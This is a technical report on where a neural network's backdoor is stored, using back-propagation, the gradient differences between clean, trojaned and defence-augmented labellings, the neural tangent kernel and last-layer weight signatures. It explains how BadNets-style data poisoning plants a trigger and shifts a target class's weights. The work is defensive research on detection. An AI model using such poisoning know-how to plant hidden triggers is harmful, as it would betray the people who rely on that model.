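# Gradient-based analysis of where a backdoor is stored in a neural network's layers

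## Backdoors, back-propagation and the three training sets

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a trained neural network. The network works normally until an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which makes it give an answer that an attacker chose in advance. This behaviour must be stored somewhere in the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Because training adjusts the weights by following gradients, one way to look for the backdoor is to check which layers' gradients change when poisoned examples are introduced.

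In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the example that most later work starts from. They trained a network to find US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and to sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They also made copies of some stop-sign images, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. The team then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

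Adding doctored examples to the training data in this way is called data poisoning. In the terms used in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), the yellow square is the trigger, "stop" is the source class (the correct class of the input without the trigger) and "speed limit" is the target class. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute the success rate only on inputs from classes other than the target. Otherwise, a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it would count as a success for the attacker even when a network with no backdoor classified it correctly.

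An attacker wants both clean accuracy and attack success to be high, because a buyer will normally test only clean accuracy. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports 85% clean accuracy and 99.2% attack success for a variant in which patched signs carried a random wrong label. Average accuracy can hide a drop in one class, though. In the yellow-square network of Gu and colleagues, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class the attacker had chosen, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. A buyer would have seen this drop by comparing the accuracy for each class with that of a network without the backdoor.

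Poisoning with false labels is only one way to plant a backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists control over the training data, over the labels and over the model itself as separate capabilities of an attacker. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. An attacker with control of the model needs no poisoned data. Microsoft researchers have planted a backdoor through small weight changes without retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). A comparison between differently labelled training sets applies to attacks like BadNets, which rely on false labels, but not to either of these cases.

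Knowing which layer holds a backdoor matters mostly because the finished weights are often all that an inspector has. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describe organisations that take models from vendors and public repositories with little or no view of the training data. The programme found that statistical analysis of weights was fast but lost much of its power on large models. Reconstructing the trigger worked better but took far more computation, and removing a backdoor without harming normal performance remained unsolved. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by shifting the models' internal activations. Shifts computed from the trigger worked better than those computed without it, but a user would not know the trigger.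 Reliably identifying the layer would narrow the search and might let a defender repair only that layer. Backdoors have become more dangerous as models have begun to act on computers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine.

### The forward pass and the loss

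Take a network with $L$ layers of weights. The input $x$ counts as layer 0, the convention of Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*. (Some texts count the input as layer 1, which moves every index up by one.) Write $a^{[0]} = x$. Each hidden layer $l = 1, \dots, L-1$ computes

$$z^{[l]} = W^{[l]} a^{[l-1]} + b^{[l]}, \qquad a^{[l]} = \varphi(z^{[l]}).$$

Here $W^{[l]}$ is the layer's weight matrix and $b^{[l]}$ is its vector of biases. The entry $W^{[l]}_{jk}$ connects neuron $k$ of layer $l-1$ to neuron $j$ of layer $l$. The vector $z^{[l]}$ holds the neurons' weighted inputs, and $a^{[l]}$ holds their outputs, called activations. The function $\varphi$ acts on each number separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

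The last layer is linear. It takes the activations $a^{[L-1]}$, the penultimate features, and turns them into one score per class:

$$z^{[L]} = W^{[L]} a^{[L-1]} + b^{[L]}.$$

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z^{[L]}_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z^{[L]}_k)}.$$

A label is a vector $y$ with a 1 in the place of the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from that label, and this report uses two versions. Squared loss is computed directly from the scores, $\ell = \tfrac12 \lVert z^{[L]} - y \rVert^2$. Cross-entropy loss is $\ell = -\log p_s$, where $p_s$ is the probability the network gives the labelled class $s$. It is near zero when $p_s$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_s$ approaches zero.

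Training lowers the average loss over the training set. The gradient of this average loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to every weight and bias, and it equals the average of the individual examples' gradients. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights and biases, so a weight decreases if its derivative is positive and increases if its derivative is negative.

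### Error terms, computed backwards

Back-propagation obtains all these derivatives in one backward sweep. It rests on an intermediate quantity, the error term of neuron $j$ in layer $l$:

$$\delta^{[l]}_j = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^{[l]}_j}.$$

The sweep starts at the output. For squared loss on linear scores, differentiation gives $\delta^{[L]} = z^{[L]} - y$ at once. For cross-entropy, substitute the softmax into the loss, which becomes $\ell = \log \sum_k \exp(z^{[L]}_k) - z^{[L]}_s$. The derivative of the first term with respect to the score of class $c$ is exactly $p_c$. The second term contributes $-1$ if $c$ is the labelled class and nothing otherwise. Both losses therefore lead to the same expression,

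$$\delta^{[L]} = \hat y - y,$$

prediction minus label, where the prediction $\hat y$ is $p$ for cross-entropy and $z^{[L]}$ for squared loss. The linear output matters here. Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, put a sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) after the last layer and keep squared loss. Their output error then carries an extra factor, the slope of the sigmoid, which is close to zero wherever the output is close to 0 or 1. With that design a confidently wrong output can produce a very small error term.

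For a hidden neuron, the chain rule does the rest. Neuron $j$ of layer $l$ affects the loss only through the weighted inputs of layer $l+1$, and it enters the weighted input of neuron $k$ there as $W^{[l+1]}_{kj}\,\varphi(z^{[l]}_j)$. Summing over all such routes gives

$$\delta^{[l]}_j = \varphi'(z^{[l]}_j) \sum_k W^{[l+1]}_{kj}\, \delta^{[l+1]}_k.$$

A neuron's error term is a weighted sum of the next layer's error terms, multiplied by the slope of the neuron's activation function. For a ReLU neuron, that slope is 1 when the weighted input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so an inactive neuron has an error term of zero.

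The weight $W^{[l]}_{jk}$ appears in only one place, the weighted input of neuron $j$, where it multiplies $a^{[l-1]}_k$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^{[l]}_{jk}} = \delta^{[l]}_j \, a^{[l-1]}_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b^{[l]}_j} = \delta^{[l]}_j.$$

A weight's gradient is its input activation times the error term of the neuron the weight feeds into. If either is zero, the example does not change that weight.

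Applying the hidden-layer rule repeatedly, from the output down to layer $l$, gives a single product:

$$\delta^{[l]} = D^{[l]} (W^{[l+1]})^{T} D^{[l+1]} \cdots (W^{[L]})^{T} (\hat y - y),$$

where $D^{[l]}$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes $\varphi'(z^{[l]}_j)$. The label occurs only in the bracket at the far right. Everything to its left depends on the input and the current weights alone, which is what makes the effect of relabelling so easy to write down.

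Despite its name, a neuron's "error term" measures sensitivity, or how much the loss would change if the neuron's weighted input changed slightly. Higham and Higham point out that it is unclear how much "blame" a hidden neuron deserves for a bad output. When looking for a backdoor, a large error term in a layer does not prove that the fault lies in that layer.

### One pass with numbers

Suppose a toy network receives two numbers, one for how strongly an image shows the shape of a stop sign and one for how strongly it shows a yellow patch. The input is a stop sign with the patch, $x = (1, 1)$. There are two hidden ReLU neurons and three classes, and all biases are zero. The weights are

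$$W^{[1]} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{[2]} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1.0 \\ -0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the rows of $W^{[2]}$ in the order stop, speed limit, warning. The first hidden neuron responds to the shape and has activation 1. The other responds to the patch and has activation 2. The class scores come out as 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, the same scores that the textbook section *Softmax Regression* uses for its own worked example, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. This little network already has a backdoor, since the patch neuron pushes the speed-limit score above the stop score.

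Now give the image its correct label, "stop", and use cross-entropy loss.

| Class | Score | Probability | Label | Error term | Gradient of weight from shape neuron | Gradient of weight from patch neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | 0.21 | 1 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −1.58 |
| Speed limit | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| Warning | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The last two columns are the error term multiplied by the activations of the two hidden neurons, 1 and 2 (the 0.21 is due to rounding). One layer back, the error term of the shape neuron is $1.0 \times (-0.79) + 0.2 \times 0.69 - 0.1 \times 0.10 = -0.66$, and that of the patch neuron is $0 \times (-0.79) + 1.0 \times 0.69 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.71$. Both neurons are active, so their slopes are 1. Both inputs are also 1, so the gradient of each first-layer weight equals its neuron's error term.

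One gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 (the multiple of the gradient that the step subtracts) lowers the weight between the patch neuron and the speed-limit score from 1.0 to 0.86, and the weight between the patch input and the patch neuron from 2 to 1.93. The step raises the probability of "stop" from 0.21 to 0.39. If the label had been "speed limit", the same forward pass would have produced output error terms of 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, and the step would have strengthened the backdoor.

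### Three labellings of the same inputs

Gradients with and without a backdoor are easier to compare when only the labels differ. The comparison therefore uses one collection of inputs, divided into three groups. Group O contains ordinary inputs. Group T contains inputs that carry the trigger. Group A contains near-trigger inputs, which carry the trigger itself or something close to it, such as a paler or smaller yellow square. A defender can find or make these inputs and then label them correctly. No input in T or A belongs to the target class, so the target label always differs from the correct one.

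The three training sets consist of these same inputs under different labels.

| Training set | O: ordinary inputs | T: trigger inputs | A: near-trigger inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | correct | correct | correct |
| Trojaned | correct | target class | target class |
| Defence-augmented | correct | target class | correct |

In the trojaned set, A is treated as trigger-bearing and has the attacker's label. In the defence-augmented set, A has its correct labels again but T is still poisoned, as it would be for a defender who can correct only some of the bad examples.

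The clean set in the table is an idealisation, because a real clean set contains no trigger inputs. Someone collecting photographs of traffic signs in good faith would not add stop signs with yellow squares and label them "stop". Guo and colleagues formally describe a poisoned training set as the union of a benign set and a separate set of poisoned samples, so the attacker's set has more inputs than the honest one. The idealisation allows a controlled comparison. At any given weights, the three sets produce identical activations and predictions, so the gradients can differ only through the labels. However, the idealised clean set trains a network to ignore the trigger, which a real clean set does not do because it doesn't train any particular response to the trigger.

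### What "stored in a layer" can mean

Early evidence suggested that the location of a backdoor depends on the task. In a network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues saw first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, but the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the image with small filters) had groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These observations concern where the network detects the trigger. Saying that a layer stores the backdoor is a stronger claim, and people use the phrase in three senses that may not all apply to the same layer.

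Saying that a backdoor is stored in a layer can mean that the layer's weights differ from those of a comparable clean network. The result depends heavily on which clean network is used as the reference. Alasmary notes that if two neurons in a hidden layer are swapped, along with all their weights, the network's outputs do not change. Two clean networks trained from different random starting points can therefore have very different weights in every layer without any meaningful difference in behaviour. The comparison makes more sense when both networks start from the same weights.

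Saying that a backdoor is stored in a layer can also mean that the layer's gradient is large when the training data contain the backdoor. Back-propagation computes this gradient directly, and it shows where training is pushing the weights at one moment. However, its size can differ between networks that behave identically. In the toy network, halving the weight from the patch input to the patch neuron, from 2 to 1, and doubling the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged for every possible input, because the neuron uses a ReLU. Yet the gradients on the outgoing weights halve, from 1.38 to 0.69 for the speed-limit score, and those on the incoming weights double, from 0.71 to 1.42. Judged by gradient size, the backdoor has moved from the last layer to the first.

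In the remaining, practical sense, a backdoor is stored in a layer if changing that layer removes the behaviour. To test this, an experimenter replaces the layer with a version from another network or from earlier in training, or retrains it on clean data, and then measures the attack success rate again. This sense matters most to a defender who wants to repair a model.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, show that gradients and retraining can give very different results when used to locate memorised examples in a network. They studied image classifiers that had memorised randomly mislabelled examples, which are related to backdoors but have no shared trigger. With 10% of the labels wrong, the mislabelled examples contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as all the correct ones together. This was true throughout the network,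 and no layer stood out. The team then reset one layer at a time to its starting values and retrained it on correctly labelled examples only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving the memorised wrong labels almost 100% of the time. A backdoor may well behave differently, because a network can learn a trigger shared by many images as a single pattern, whereas it has to memorise random errors separately.

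Replacing or retraining layers can also give ambiguous results. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), a study of mislabelled examples in language models, found that gradient magnitudes did not reliably pinpoint layers, so it also tested layer swapping and retraining. It cautions that a behaviour can disappear after a layer is retrained even if that layer did not store it. Retraining can reach any of several solutions that fit the clean data equally well, and only some preserve the behaviour.

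## How changing labels changes the gradient

If the label of one training image changes from "stop" to "speed limit" while the network's weights stay fixed, the error at the output changes but the activations and class scores do not. Back-propagation is linear in that error, so the change in every layer's gradient is given by a short formula that does not include the network's predictions.

### The predictions cancel

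Collect all the weights and biases in one long vector $\theta$, and write $z(x)$ for the class scores of input $x$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to $\theta$, with one row for each class and one column for each weight or bias. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one example is the transposed Jacobian (marked $\top$) times the error at the output:

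$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = J(x)^{\top} (\hat y - y).$$

As before, $\hat y$ stands for the scores under squared loss and the softmax probabilities $p$ under cross-entropy. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) and *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) use the squared-loss version. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues derived the cross-entropy version for networks trained on partly mislabelled images and stressed that a wrong label affects the gradient only through the term $p - y$.

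Now take two training sets that contain the same $n$ inputs, one with labels $y_i$ and the other with labels $y'_i$. At the same weights, input $i$ has the same Jacobian $J_i$ and the same prediction $\hat y_i$ in both sets. Subtracting one average gradient from the other gives

$$\frac1n \sum_i J_i^{\top}(\hat y_i - y_i) - \frac1n \sum_i J_i^{\top}(\hat y_i - y'_i) = \frac1n \sum_i J_i^{\top}(y'_i - y_i).$$

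The labels appear in reverse order because the gradient contains the label with a minus sign. Inputs with the same label in both sets contribute nothing to the difference. The formula covers every layer because $J_i$ has a column for every weight. Keeping only the columns for layer $l$ gives the difference for that layer.

The same result also follows from the loss. Cross-entropy with correct class $s$ equals $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k) - z_s$. Changing the label to the target class $t$ changes only the last term, so the loss under the correct label minus the loss under the target label is $z_t - z_s$. Squared loss expands to $\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2 - z_s + \tfrac12$, which gives the same difference. This difference is the target's margin, the amount by which the target class outscores the correct one. Its gradient is $J^{\top}$ times the target label minus the correct label.

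The formula holds in the toy network from the previous section. With the label "stop", the gradient of the weight from the patch neuron to the speed-limit score is 1.38. With the label "speed limit", the error term is −0.31 and the gradient is −0.62. The difference is 2.00, which is the patch neuron's activation of 2 times the label difference of 1. The predicted probability of 0.69 cancels. In the first layer, the gradient of the weight from the patch input to the patch neuron changes from 0.71 to −0.29, a difference of 1.00 that also depends only on activations and weights.

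### The sums $G_T$ and $G_A$

For each input in the trigger group T or the near-trigger group A, let $d_i$ be the target label minus the correct label. It has a 1 in the place of the target class, a −1 in the place of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Define

$$G_T = \sum_{i \in T} J_i^{\top} d_i, \qquad G_A = \sum_{i \in A} J_i^{\top} d_i.$$

Each sum is the gradient of the target's total margin over one group. Moving the weights along $G_T$ makes the target class win by more on the trigger inputs, and moving them against $G_T$ weakens the backdoor. The clean and trojaned sets disagree about the labels of both groups, while the clean and defence-augmented sets disagree only about T. Hence

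$$\nabla_{\text{clean}} - \nabla_{\text{trojaned}} = \tfrac1n (G_T + G_A), \qquad \nabla_{\text{clean}} - \nabla_{\text{augmented}} = \tfrac1n\, G_T.$$

Call these the clean–trojaned gap and the clean–augmented gap.

The gap between the gradients for two labellings has no error term, so it changes during training only because the Jacobians change. The size of a gradient on one training set, by contrast, rises and falls with the prediction errors. Liu and colleagues proved for a simple linear classifier that, early in training, the errors shrink on correctly labelled examples and grow on mislabelled ones. When they randomly flipped 40% of the labels in an image dataset, a deep network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and later memorised the wrong labels.

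If training a backdoored network has brought the gradient on the trojaned set to zero, the gradient on the idealised clean set at the final weights is the whole clean–trojaned gap. Computing this gradient therefore measures $G_T + G_A$, although no such term appears in the training code.

### When the clean–trojaned gap is the larger one

The algebra supports only a qualified version of the intuitive claim that restoring some correct labels brings the gradient closer to the clean one, which would make the clean–trojaned gap the larger of the two. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) states the claim as a theorem for individual weights, and a later section examines the proof.

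For a single weight, let $u$ be its entry in $G_T$ and $v$ its entry in $G_A$. The clean–trojaned gap is larger in size if $(u+v)^2 > u^2$, which simplifies to

$$v\,(v + 2u) > 0.$$

If $u$ is not zero, adding $v$ makes the clean–trojaned gap larger only if $v$ has the same sign as $u$, or has the opposite sign and more than twice the magnitude. For example, when $u = 3$, setting $v = 1$ gives a sum of 4, so the gap is larger. Setting $v = -2$ gives 1, so the gap is smaller, and setting $v = -7$ gives −4, so the gap is larger but has the opposite sign.

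For the whole gradient vector, the comparison is between lengths. Expanding $\lVert G_T + G_A\rVert^2 > \lVert G_T\rVert^2$ gives

$$\lVert G_A \rVert^2 + 2\, G_T \cdot G_A > 0.$$

The condition holds whenever the inner product is positive. If the inner product is negative, the condition fails only when $G_A$ is too short to offset it. For example, with two weights and $G_T = (3, 0)$, choosing $G_A = (-2, 1)$ makes the left-hand side $5 - 12 = -7$, so the condition fails and the gradient's squared length drops from 9 to 2. With $G_A = (-2, 4)$, the left-hand side is $20 - 12 = 8$, and the squared length rises from 9 to 17.

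The condition requires the cosine of the angle between $G_A$ and $G_T$ to exceed $-\lVert G_A\rVert / (2\lVert G_T\rVert)$. If $G_A$ is more than twice as long as $G_T$, the condition holds at any angle. If $G_A$ is only a tenth as long, as it might be when a defender has corrected just a few labels, the condition fails once the angle passes about 93 degrees.

Both outcomes occur in the toy network. Let T contain only the stop sign with the patch, $x = (1, 1)$. The single member of A is either a stop sign with a half-strength patch, $(1, 0.5)$, or a warning sign with a full patch and an outline somewhat like a stop sign's, $(0.5, 1)$. The table compares the length of $G_T$ with that of $G_T + G_A$, leaving out the biases. In the last row, the weight from the patch neuron to the speed-limit score is zero, as if the network had not yet learned the backdoor.

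| Near-trigger input | Weight from patch neuron to speed-limit score | First layer: $G_T$, then $G_T + G_A$ | Last layer: $G_T$, then $G_T + G_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, half-strength patch | 1.0 | 1.81, 3.20 | 3.16, 5.10 |
| Warning sign, full patch | 1.0 | 1.81, 2.42 | 3.16, 5.24 |
| Warning sign, full patch | 0 | 1.13, 0.85 | 3.16, 5.24 |

With the half-strength patch, the entries in $G_T$ and $G_A$ have the same sign for every weight that relabelling affects. With the warning sign, each layer still passes as a whole, but the two weights into the shape neuron fail. The weight from the shape input has −0.8 in $G_T$ and +0.15 in $G_A$, so its entry shrinks in size from 0.8 to 0.65. The weight from the patch input has −0.8 and +0.3, so its entry shrinks to 0.5. The signs differ because the shape neuron supports "stop" more than "speed limit", but "speed limit" more than "warning".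 Raising its activation therefore lowers the target's margin over "stop" and raises its margin over "warning". If A contained eleven copies of the warning sign, the entries in $G_A$ would be 1.65 and 3.3. Both are more than twice 0.8, so both weights would pass.

In the last row, the first layer as a whole fails, but the full network still passes because the last layer outweighs the first, and the combined length rises from 3.36 to 5.31. A result for the full gradient can therefore hide the opposite result in one layer, which is a problem when trying to find which layer holds the backdoor. The next section describes the last layer's own fixed sign pattern.

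### The inner product as a kernel

Everything uncertain in the whole-vector condition sits in $G_T \cdot G_A$. Writing out the two sums gives one term for each pair of a trigger input and a near-trigger input:

$$G_T \cdot G_A = \sum_{i \in T} \sum_{j \in A} d_i^{\top} K(x_i, x_j)\, d_j, \qquad K(x, x') = J(x)\, J(x')^{\top}.$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how a network's outputs change during training. It has one row and one column for each class. The entry in row $c$ and column $k$ is the inner product of the gradient of class $c$'s score on input $x$ and the gradient of class $k$'s score on input $x'$. The kernel depends on the current weights but not on the labels or the loss. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) call the kernel "empirical"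 when the network is finite and the weights come from some point in its training.

The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) therefore propose it in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* as a measure of how similar two inputs are to a network. If any attempt to change the output on one also changes the output on the other, the network hardly distinguishes them. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), one large training step on an image of a handwritten 4 also raised the probability of "4" on an image of a 9, but hardly changed the predictions for a 0.

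The label differences $d_i$ and $d_j$ isolate the part of this influence that concerns the backdoor. If a defender lowers the target's margin on the near-trigger inputs by subtracting a small multiple $\tau G_A$ from the weights, the total margin on the trigger inputs changes, to first order, by $-\tau\, G_T \cdot G_A$. Correcting A therefore also weakens the backdoor on T when the inner product is positive, and strengthens it when the inner product is negative. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) proposes a repair method that subtracts from the weights a small multiple of the gradient on the corrected data minus the gradient on the original data, both at the current weights. When only the labels of A need correcting, this update is exactly a step along $-G_A$.

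Whenever a small correction on A helps against the trigger inputs, the clean–trojaned gap is the larger one. The converse doesn't hold, because the gap can also be larger when $G_A$ has a large norm, even if correcting A would slightly strengthen the backdoor on T.

The inner product also splits by layer, since the columns of the Jacobian do. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) uses this split for networks with one hidden layer, computing one kernel for the inner weights and another for the outer weights. In a fully connected layer, each pair of inputs contributes

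$$(b_i \cdot b_j)\,(a_i \cdot a_j + 1),$$

where $a$ holds the activations entering the layer, $b$ holds the derivatives of the target's margin with respect to the layer's weighted inputs, and the 1 comes from the biases. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so the second factor is positive and the sign depends on $b_i \cdot b_j$. This product is positive if, on balance, raising the same neurons favours the target on both inputs. In the last row of the table the two vectors are $(-0.8, 0)$ and $(0.3, -0.2)$, whose product is −0.24.

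The kernel does not factor as neatly for convolutional layers, because each filter weight acts at many positions in the image. Charpiat and colleagues explain that the gradient adds up the contributions from all positions before the kernel compares two inputs. The kernel can therefore be large for two images with the same patch in different corners.

This problem does not arise in very wide networks at the start of training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, at random starting weights, the kernel approaches a single number $\kappa(x, x')$ times the identity matrix as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Each pair then contributes $\kappa(x_i, x_j)$ times $d_i \cdot d_j$, which is 2 if the two inputs have the same correct class and 1 otherwise. With ReLU neurons and non-negative pixel values, their formula for $\kappa$ never gives a negative number, so the inner product cannot be negative.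 The toy network, with two hidden neurons and hand-picked weights, is far from that limit. Practical networks lie somewhere between, and this result does not establish what the kernel implies about their trained weights.

### What the derivation assumes

The cancellation requires the same inputs and the same weights. Two networks fully trained on different datasets have different weights, so their Jacobians and predictions differ, and the formula does not describe the difference between the networks.

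Using a real clean set, which contains no trigger inputs, also breaks the cancellation. If the gradients are sums over examples, the trojaned gradient minus the clean one is then

$$\sum_{i \in T \cup A} J_i^{\top} (\hat y_i - y_t),$$

with $y_t$ the target label. The predictions remain, and the expression shrinks towards zero as the network learns to give the target label. An analyst who compared gradients in this way would tend to find the smallest difference just when the backdoor was working best. Averages cause a further mismatch because the sets differ in size: the ordinary inputs no longer cancel unless both gradients use the same divisor.

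*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* points out that a generative model's training text supplies both the inputs (the preceding tokens) and the labels (the tokens to predict). In a language model, replacing a correct answer with the attacker's answer changes only the label at the first token that differs, so the formula applies there. For every later token in the answer, the input has changed as well.

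The loss must have an output gradient equal to prediction minus label. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) describes a broad family of such losses, including squared loss and cross-entropy. In this family, the label $y$ interacts with the scores $z$ only through the term $-z \cdot y$, so changing the label changes the loss by a linear function of the scores. The hinge loss fits the framework only with a "prediction" that itself depends on the label, so the prediction does not cancel when the gradients for two different labels are subtracted.

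Squared loss also fails when it is applied to softmax probabilities rather than scores, because the label difference is then multiplied by $2(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top})$. The diagonal part of this factor, $2p_c(1-p_c)$ for class $c$, appears in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. If a network is 99% sure of one class, the entry for that class is about 0.02, so relabelling hardly changes the gradient. Cross-entropy with class weights, a common remedy for unbalanced data, fails because relabelling an input changes the weight on its whole error term, including the prediction.

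Three common training techniques affect the result to different degrees.

**Label smoothing** replaces each label with a mixture of itself and the uniform distribution over classes (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022, *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*). The uniform part, which has weight $\varepsilon$, cancels between the sets, so every label difference shrinks to $(1-\varepsilon)\,d_i$. Both gaps shrink by the same factor, so neither condition changes.

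Weight decay adds a multiple of the current weights to the gradient. This term is the same for all three sets, so it cancels exactly when one gradient is subtracted from another, but it does affect the individual gradients. Where training with weight decay has settled, the data part of the trojaned gradient balances the decay term instead of being zero.

**Batch normalisation** rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over the current batch, so one image's scores depend on the other images in the batch. These statistics do not depend on the labels, so the formula still holds if all three sets use identical batches and each $J_i$ includes the effect of the weights on the batch statistics. But $J_i$ then depends on the whole batch, as does the kernel between two images. Hayase and Oh left batch normalisation out of one of their networks because their kernel software did not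 yet support it. An analyst can avoid the dependence on the batch by computing all three gradients in evaluation mode, with the same stored averages in place of the batch statistics.

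## The last layer: why the target class's weights shift

The gradient of a last-layer weight is a feature's activation times the error for one class, so a wrong label directly changes that gradient. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argued from this that a backdoor should raise the average weight of its target class. They built a detector that uses only the last layer's weights and needs no images.

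### What each image does to a row of weights

Let $W_c$ be the row of weights that produces the score of class $c$, let $a_i$ be the penultimate features of image $i$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. With cross-entropy loss, one step of gradient descent on $n$ images turns the row into

$$W_c + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (y_{ic} - p_{ic})\, a_i .$$

If image $i$ has the label $c$, then $y_{ic}$ is 1 and the bracket is positive. Otherwise the bracket is $-p_{ic}$, which is negative. The row for class $c$ therefore gains a share of the features of every image labeled $c$ and loses a share of the features of every other image. In a clean training set, the "speed limit" row gains features only from speed-limit signs.

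If an attacker adds a poisoned image of a stop sign with a small sticker, most of the sign is still visible, so the image's features should resemble those of the clean one. Fields and colleagues write them as $a + \Delta$, where $a$ is the clean feature vector and $\Delta$ is the change the trigger causes. Because the poisoned image is labeled "speed limit", the speed-limit row gains both $a$ and $\Delta$. If the attacker poisons images from every class, the target row gains features from every class, while each other row still gains features only from its own class.

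ReLU features are never negative, so a gain cannot lower any weight in the target row. Fields and colleagues therefore expected that row to end up with the highest average weight. Reese and colleagues give the same intuition for the finished network, that the target class has to accept a much wider range of features than the other classes.

This reasoning mostly leaves out what the speed-limit row loses. Whenever the network gives a clean stop sign some probability of being a speed-limit sign, training subtracts from that row the same features that the poisoned stop sign added. A small example shows how much of the gain remains.

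### One step from zero weights

A small example has three classes and four features. Clean images of classes 1, 2 and 3 have the feature vectors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The trigger adds $e_4$. The training set contains one clean image of each class, plus triggered copies of the images from classes 1 and 2, both labeled as class 3.

All last-layer weights start at zero, so every class has a probability of 1/3 on every image. Each image then adds 2/3 of its features to its label's row and subtracts 1/3 of them from each of the other two rows. The table shows the result of one step on all five images, in units of $\eta/n$.

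| Row | Weight on $e_1$ | Weight on $e_2$ | Weight on $e_3$ | Weight on $e_4$ (trigger) | Row sum | Row sum without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 | −4/3 | 0 |
| Class 2 | −2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 | −4/3 | 0 |
| Class 3 (target) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 0 |

The target row rises, and the other two fall by the same total amount. This happens because an image's probabilities and its label both add up to one, so its errors over the classes add up to zero.

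Half of the rise is unrelated to the trigger. Three of the five images have the label 3, and if they had been ordinary images of class 3, with the feature vector $e_3$, the row sums would still have been −2/3, −2/3 and 4/3. An experiment on real networks therefore has to rule out class imbalance as the cause.

After one step in this example, a clean image of class 1 has equal scores for classes 1 and 3, because both rows have a weight of 1/3 on $e_1$. In a second step with $\eta/n = 1$, the target row's weight on $e_1$ falls from 0.33 to 0.07, because the clean image now pushes it down harder than the triggered copy pushes it up. The target row's weight on the trigger feature keeps growing, from 1.33 to 1.65. So after two steps, the source-class features on which the argument relies are already fading from the target row, and most of the remaining weight is on the trigger feature.

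### The same sign on every last-layer weight

The last layer also settles the comparison of the three training sets that the previous section left open for the network as a whole. A class's score depends only on that class's own row, so the entry of $G_T$ for class $c$ and feature $k$ is

$$\sum_{i \in T} d_{ic}\, a_{ik}.$$

In the target row, $d_{ic}$ is 1 for every trigger input, so each entry is a sum of activations. In any other row, $d_{ic}$ is −1 for trigger inputs whose correct class is $c$ and 0 for the rest, so each entry is minus a sum of activations. If the features are never negative, every entry of $G_T$ is zero or positive in the target row and zero or negative in the other rows. The same holds for $G_A$, because the argument doesn't depend on which inputs are in the group. The biases follow the same pattern, with 1 in place of the activation.

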